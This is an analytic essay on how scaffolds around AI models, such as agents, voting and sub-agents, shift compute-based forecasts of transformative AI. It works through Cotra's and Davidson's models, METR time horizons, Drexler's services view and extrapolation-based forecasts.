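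The size of a gain, measured in training compute, also depends on how much ordinary training helps. When extra training barely raises a score, even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text, improved further when it took a majority vote among many answers. According to a fitted curve, the vote multiplied the gain from fine-tuning by about 700 on competition mathematics (from 1,700 to 1.2 million) but only by 1.2 on school arithmetic problems. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible.

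### From a gain to a date

Suppose a bare model needs training compute *C* for some task, and a scaffold reduces this to *C*/*g*. If the largest training run today uses *C*₀ and this grows by a factor of *r* each year, developers can afford the bare model after log(*C*/*C*₀)/log *r* years. The scaffold brings that date forward by

log *g* / log *r* years.

The saving doesn't depend on *C*, so a forecaster can calculate it without knowing how much compute transformative AI needs. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for AI models since 2010, a scaffold equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute saves about 1.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which reduces the saving to 1.4 years. The 90% interval for that growth rate,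 4 to 6 times a year, gives a saving of 1.3 to 1.7 years.

This still overstates the saving in a forecast like Cotra's, because each year better algorithms also reduce the compute required. Astral Codex Ten cites John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data, in which compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, so a tenfold gain saves only about a year.

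Cotra expected much slower progress. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, she assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half, and the compute required would halve every two to three. Together these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

| Gain from the scaffold | Years saved, Cotra's assumptions (2.5× a year) | Training compute alone (5×) | Compute and algorithms (10.7×) |
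|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

A scaffold saves more time when compute grows slowly, and growth may soon slow. Part of the recent growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because longer runs would no longer make economic sense. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold gain would save 1.8 years. The top companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue indefinitely, and that their growth would then depend more on total chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute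 grew at the same rate, a tenfold gain would save two and a half years.

The formula also depends on how *g* is defined. Davidson and colleagues define the gain as the extra compute an unaided model needs to match an aided one, but a forecaster needs to know how much less compute an aided model can use without losing performance. The two are equal only if the gain is the same for models of every size, and chain-of-thought prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more. If a scaffold makes a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP perform like one trained with 10³¹, a model trained with 10²⁹ may be too weak to gain as much from it.

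### What METR's horizons imply

METR's time horizons provide a more recent estimate of *g*. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that horizons and effective compute were both growing about tenfold a year. On that trend, a scaffold that doubles an agent's horizon is worth about as much as doubling effective compute. At the most favourable end of the rough ranges for METR's February test, Claude Code multiplied Opus 4.5's horizon by 2.8 relative to ReAct, which implies a gain of about 3.

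On the older trend, horizons grew only about 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute was already growing tenfold a year, each doubling of the horizon took nearly four times as much effective compute, and the same scaffold would be worth about a sevenfold increase in it. Neither this estimate nor the previous one contradicts the more than tenfold gain for LATS, because LATS was compared with a simple prompt, whereas METR compared two working agents.

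Since a forecaster can convert a longer horizon directly into months, going through training compute only adds another uncertain number.

### A fixed gain and a growing one

If scaffolds keep improving, so that the gain grows by a factor of *h* each year from a starting value of *g*₀, the waiting time becomes

(log(*C*/*C*₀) − log *g*₀) / (log *r* + log *h*).

The next table compares a scaffold whose gain stays at 10 with one whose gain starts at 1 and doubles every year. It uses fivefold growth in training compute and ignores improvements in algorithms.

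| Compute needed by a bare model, relative to today's largest run | Years with no scaffold | Fixed gain of 10 | Gain doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 million times | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The fixed gain shortens the wait by 1.4 years, however long the wait is, while the growing gain shortens it by 30%. A forecast for the distant future can therefore be far off if it leaves out a growing gain, but only slightly off if it leaves out a fixed one.

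According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast went wrong by assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the improvements compounded at those two rates differ by a factor of 65, which is more than most plausible estimates of what a single scaffold is worth in training compute.

Nobody has measured *h*. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time or how much they can still improve. If scaffolds can still improve a lot, especially once AI systems design them, they say scaffolds will need to be tracked alongside models. Otherwise, they say, the field will settle on the best designs and progress from scaffolds will mostly stop.

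On familiar coding tasks, *h* seems to be close to 1. Qwen Code's solve rate did not rise significantly over 35 releases, and Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. *h* may be higher on less familiar work, where scaffold gains are larger. It is hard to estimate because, once models have learned to do what scaffolds used to do, a forecaster could count the same gain twice, in *h* and in better training.

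Even a fixed gain could raise the growth rate if it made agents more useful for AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that fairly simple scaffold improvements would make AI significantly more useful than the systems in wide public use, and says that more useful AI speeds up AI progress. A tenfold gain would then save at least 1.4 years, because *r* would rise.

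### The case for counting one model

Even if the threshold claim is true and no scaffold can make a weak model do transformative work, it doesn't follow that a forecaster should count only the compute for one training run. The claim implies that a good enough model is necessary, but it leaves open how good the model must be and whether that depends on the rest of the system.

One practical reason to count a single model is that researchers can measure compute in FLOP, whereas data and algorithms have no standard units, as Epoch AI explains in its guide. The quality of a scaffold has no comparable unit either. Trends in compute are also long and fairly regular.

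Cotra's method can also be read as giving a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build it, so any cleverer method, including a better scaffold, should only bring the date forward. This argument is reasonable if the estimate of the required compute is right, but readers usually treat 2052 as a median forecast rather than an upper bound.

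Scaffolds also take little time or training to develop, and they tend to appear soon after a suitable model. LATS required no training, and METR needed only four days to adapt its scaffold to o1-preview. Many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied begin to work only when the model is large enough. If a suitable scaffold appears within weeks of a suitable model, the model's date is a good guide to the agent's date, provided the forecaster already knows which model is suitable. A scaffold worth a factor of 10 in training compute makes a smaller model suitable, and developers can train that model 1.4 years earlier.

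The best defence is probably that other uncertainties are much larger. In Cotra's report, the median compute for a roughly brain-sized network ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon length. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes ten years to cover those seven orders of magnitude, compared with 1.4 years for the gain from a scaffold.

The method has also done better than its original forecast date suggests. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's later version of the model, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030, which Astral Codex Ten notes matches current opinion. This is only weak evidence that counting one model works, since current opinion may also be wrong.

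### The case against

Several parts of a modern agent don't fit into the compute for one training run, and they cause different amounts of trouble.

**Many copies.** Cotra already assumes that her transformative model runs in many copies, but her calculation doesn't account for how much more they can do by working together on one project. In 2026 she argued that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour bug fix, but they can split a month-long software project, and projects that take years of work almost always consist of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and others as workers, and together they might make progress on projects of any size.

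Dividing work among teams could greatly reduce the compute requirement in Cotra's 2020 calculation, because that requirement is proportional to the effective horizon *H*. The median for her medium-horizon hypothesis (about nine hours) is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. For the long-horizon hypothesis (about a year), Epoch AI's guide gives about 10³⁷ and her own report about 10³⁸. If teams made the longer horizon unnecessary, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 300 using the guide's figure, or about 3,000 using hers. With compute growing fivefold a year, those reductions are equivalent to about three and a half and five years of growth. But *H* measures how long a model has to act before its developers can judge the result, not the length of task an agent can complete. Cotra doubts that dividing work will fully succeed, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand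 the whole might itself take two months.

Anthropic's research system combined a large model with smaller ones, so its training compute is the total of several runs. Adding a model that took a tenth of the large model's compute raises that total by only 10%. A mixture of equal specialists would be a bigger problem for a forecast. If a hundred specialised models, each trained with 1% of *C*, could replace one general model trained with *C*, the total would be the same, but different companies could train them at different times. The largest run needed would then be possible 2.9 years earlier than a run using all of *C*.

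AlphaCode shows how far inference compute can replace training compute. A model with 300 million parameters that made a million attempts at each problem beat a model with 9 billion parameters that made a thousand, even though the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. This substitution works only when software can pick good answers out of a million, as programs that test code often can.

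The extra inference a scaffold needs also limits its practical value. Under the usual rules for efficient training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so each call takes about a third as much compute. A scaffold that multiplies the smaller model's inference by 80 would then use about 25 times as much compute per task as one answer from the larger model. Davidson and colleagues point out that this extra compute matters little for demonstrating an ability but a lot for using it widely. A transformative system has to be used widely, so a forecaster would need to estimate when society can afford to run it as well as when someone can afford to train it.

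InstructGPT was an early model that OpenAI post-trained on human examples and preferences. The post-training used about 0.3% of the model's training compute. It produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many language benchmarks. A forecast based on total training compute would include that 0.3% without showing how much it achieved.

Reinforcement learning has made the same problem larger. *METR Time Horizons* compares two years of horizons doubling every three and a half months with two years at the older rate of every seven months. Horizons end up about ten times longer at the faster pace, although compute spending did not grow faster to match. The post concludes that capability depends less on total training compute than people had thought. It also predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning came to use a large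 share of the compute. In November 2026, METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Running many copies of a model and using more inference compute seem to weaken the idea most. A forecaster can add up the training compute for several models, including post-training, but the compute used to run them is a separate quantity that can partly replace training compute.

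### Where Cotra, Davidson, Drexler and Gundlach stand

Cotra has kept the compute requirement but changed many of the inputs. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast mainly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen surprisingly fast progress.

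By 2026 she was forecasting software abilities directly from time horizons. In January she expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and in March, after seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is closer to her first estimate, but METR had changed its tasks and measured only public models.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model kept Cotra's requirement and added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In a paper that same year, Davidson, Denain and others argued that techniques that need little compute would keep improving models after their initial training. They recommended tracking how the compute-equivalent gain grows, which would supply the missing value of *h*. A forecaster could combine the two ideas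 by including the gain as another source of growth in effective compute.

Drexler rejects the single model as the natural unit. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes general intelligence in terms of services and the automation of research and development. His later restatement, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, separates learning from performing, since people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. On his view, one part of a larger system could develop new skills and another could use them, so no model would need both abilities, whereas Cotra's single model probably would.

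Drexler considers recent developments consistent with his framework. Agents with tools, sub-agents and specialised scaffolds resemble a collection of services, but most of them call the same few general-purpose models. The compute used to train those models is therefore more informative for a forecast than it would be if each service ran on its own specialised model.

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, even though future models might design their own tools as needed. They also expect scaffolds to become expensive, as companies use more inference compute to improve them and run complicated groups of models on long tasks. This would weaken the argument that scaffolds are a cheap addition that follows the model. They suspect scaffolds may help expensive models most, in which case *g* would grow with training compute instead of replacing it.

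Their hundredfold difference between scaffolds is in the price of running an agent, so it isn't a value of *g*. Nothing in their data supports treating it as a hundredfold saving in training compute, which would give 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth instead of their two years.

### Forecasts that extrapolate results

Many current forecasts start from what agents can already do instead of estimating how much compute a transformative model needs. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* extrapolated a trend in which agents' time horizons doubled every 170 days. On that trend, agents would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years, by which point automation might be speeding up AI research substantially. If each doubling took 110 days, which is close to METR's latest estimate, the roughly 8.6 doublings in those four years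 would take 2.6 years.

One milestone in the August 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues use time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) to estimate when it will arrive. They prefer uplift, partly because they have a clearer idea of what level of uplift would correspond to the milestone than of what time horizon would.

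In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. The calculation needs no separate term for better scaffolds, because programmers use whole agents and any improvement in the scaffold raises the uplift.

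In November the group moved its forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They checked this against several simple extrapolations. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. None of these forecasts starts from the compute needed to train one transformative model.

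Such forecasts avoid the problem of choosing a unit, but they have to guess which result corresponds to transformative AI. Lifland and colleagues say they don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the predicted date a great deal.

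Extrapolation alone also can't show what happens when the causes of a trend change. *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing to scale compute after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so progress would probably slow if developers had not reached general intelligence by then. The AI Futures Project therefore keeps effective compute in its full model. In that model, measured results determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The growth of computing power, better algorithms and the automation of research determine when developers reach that amount.
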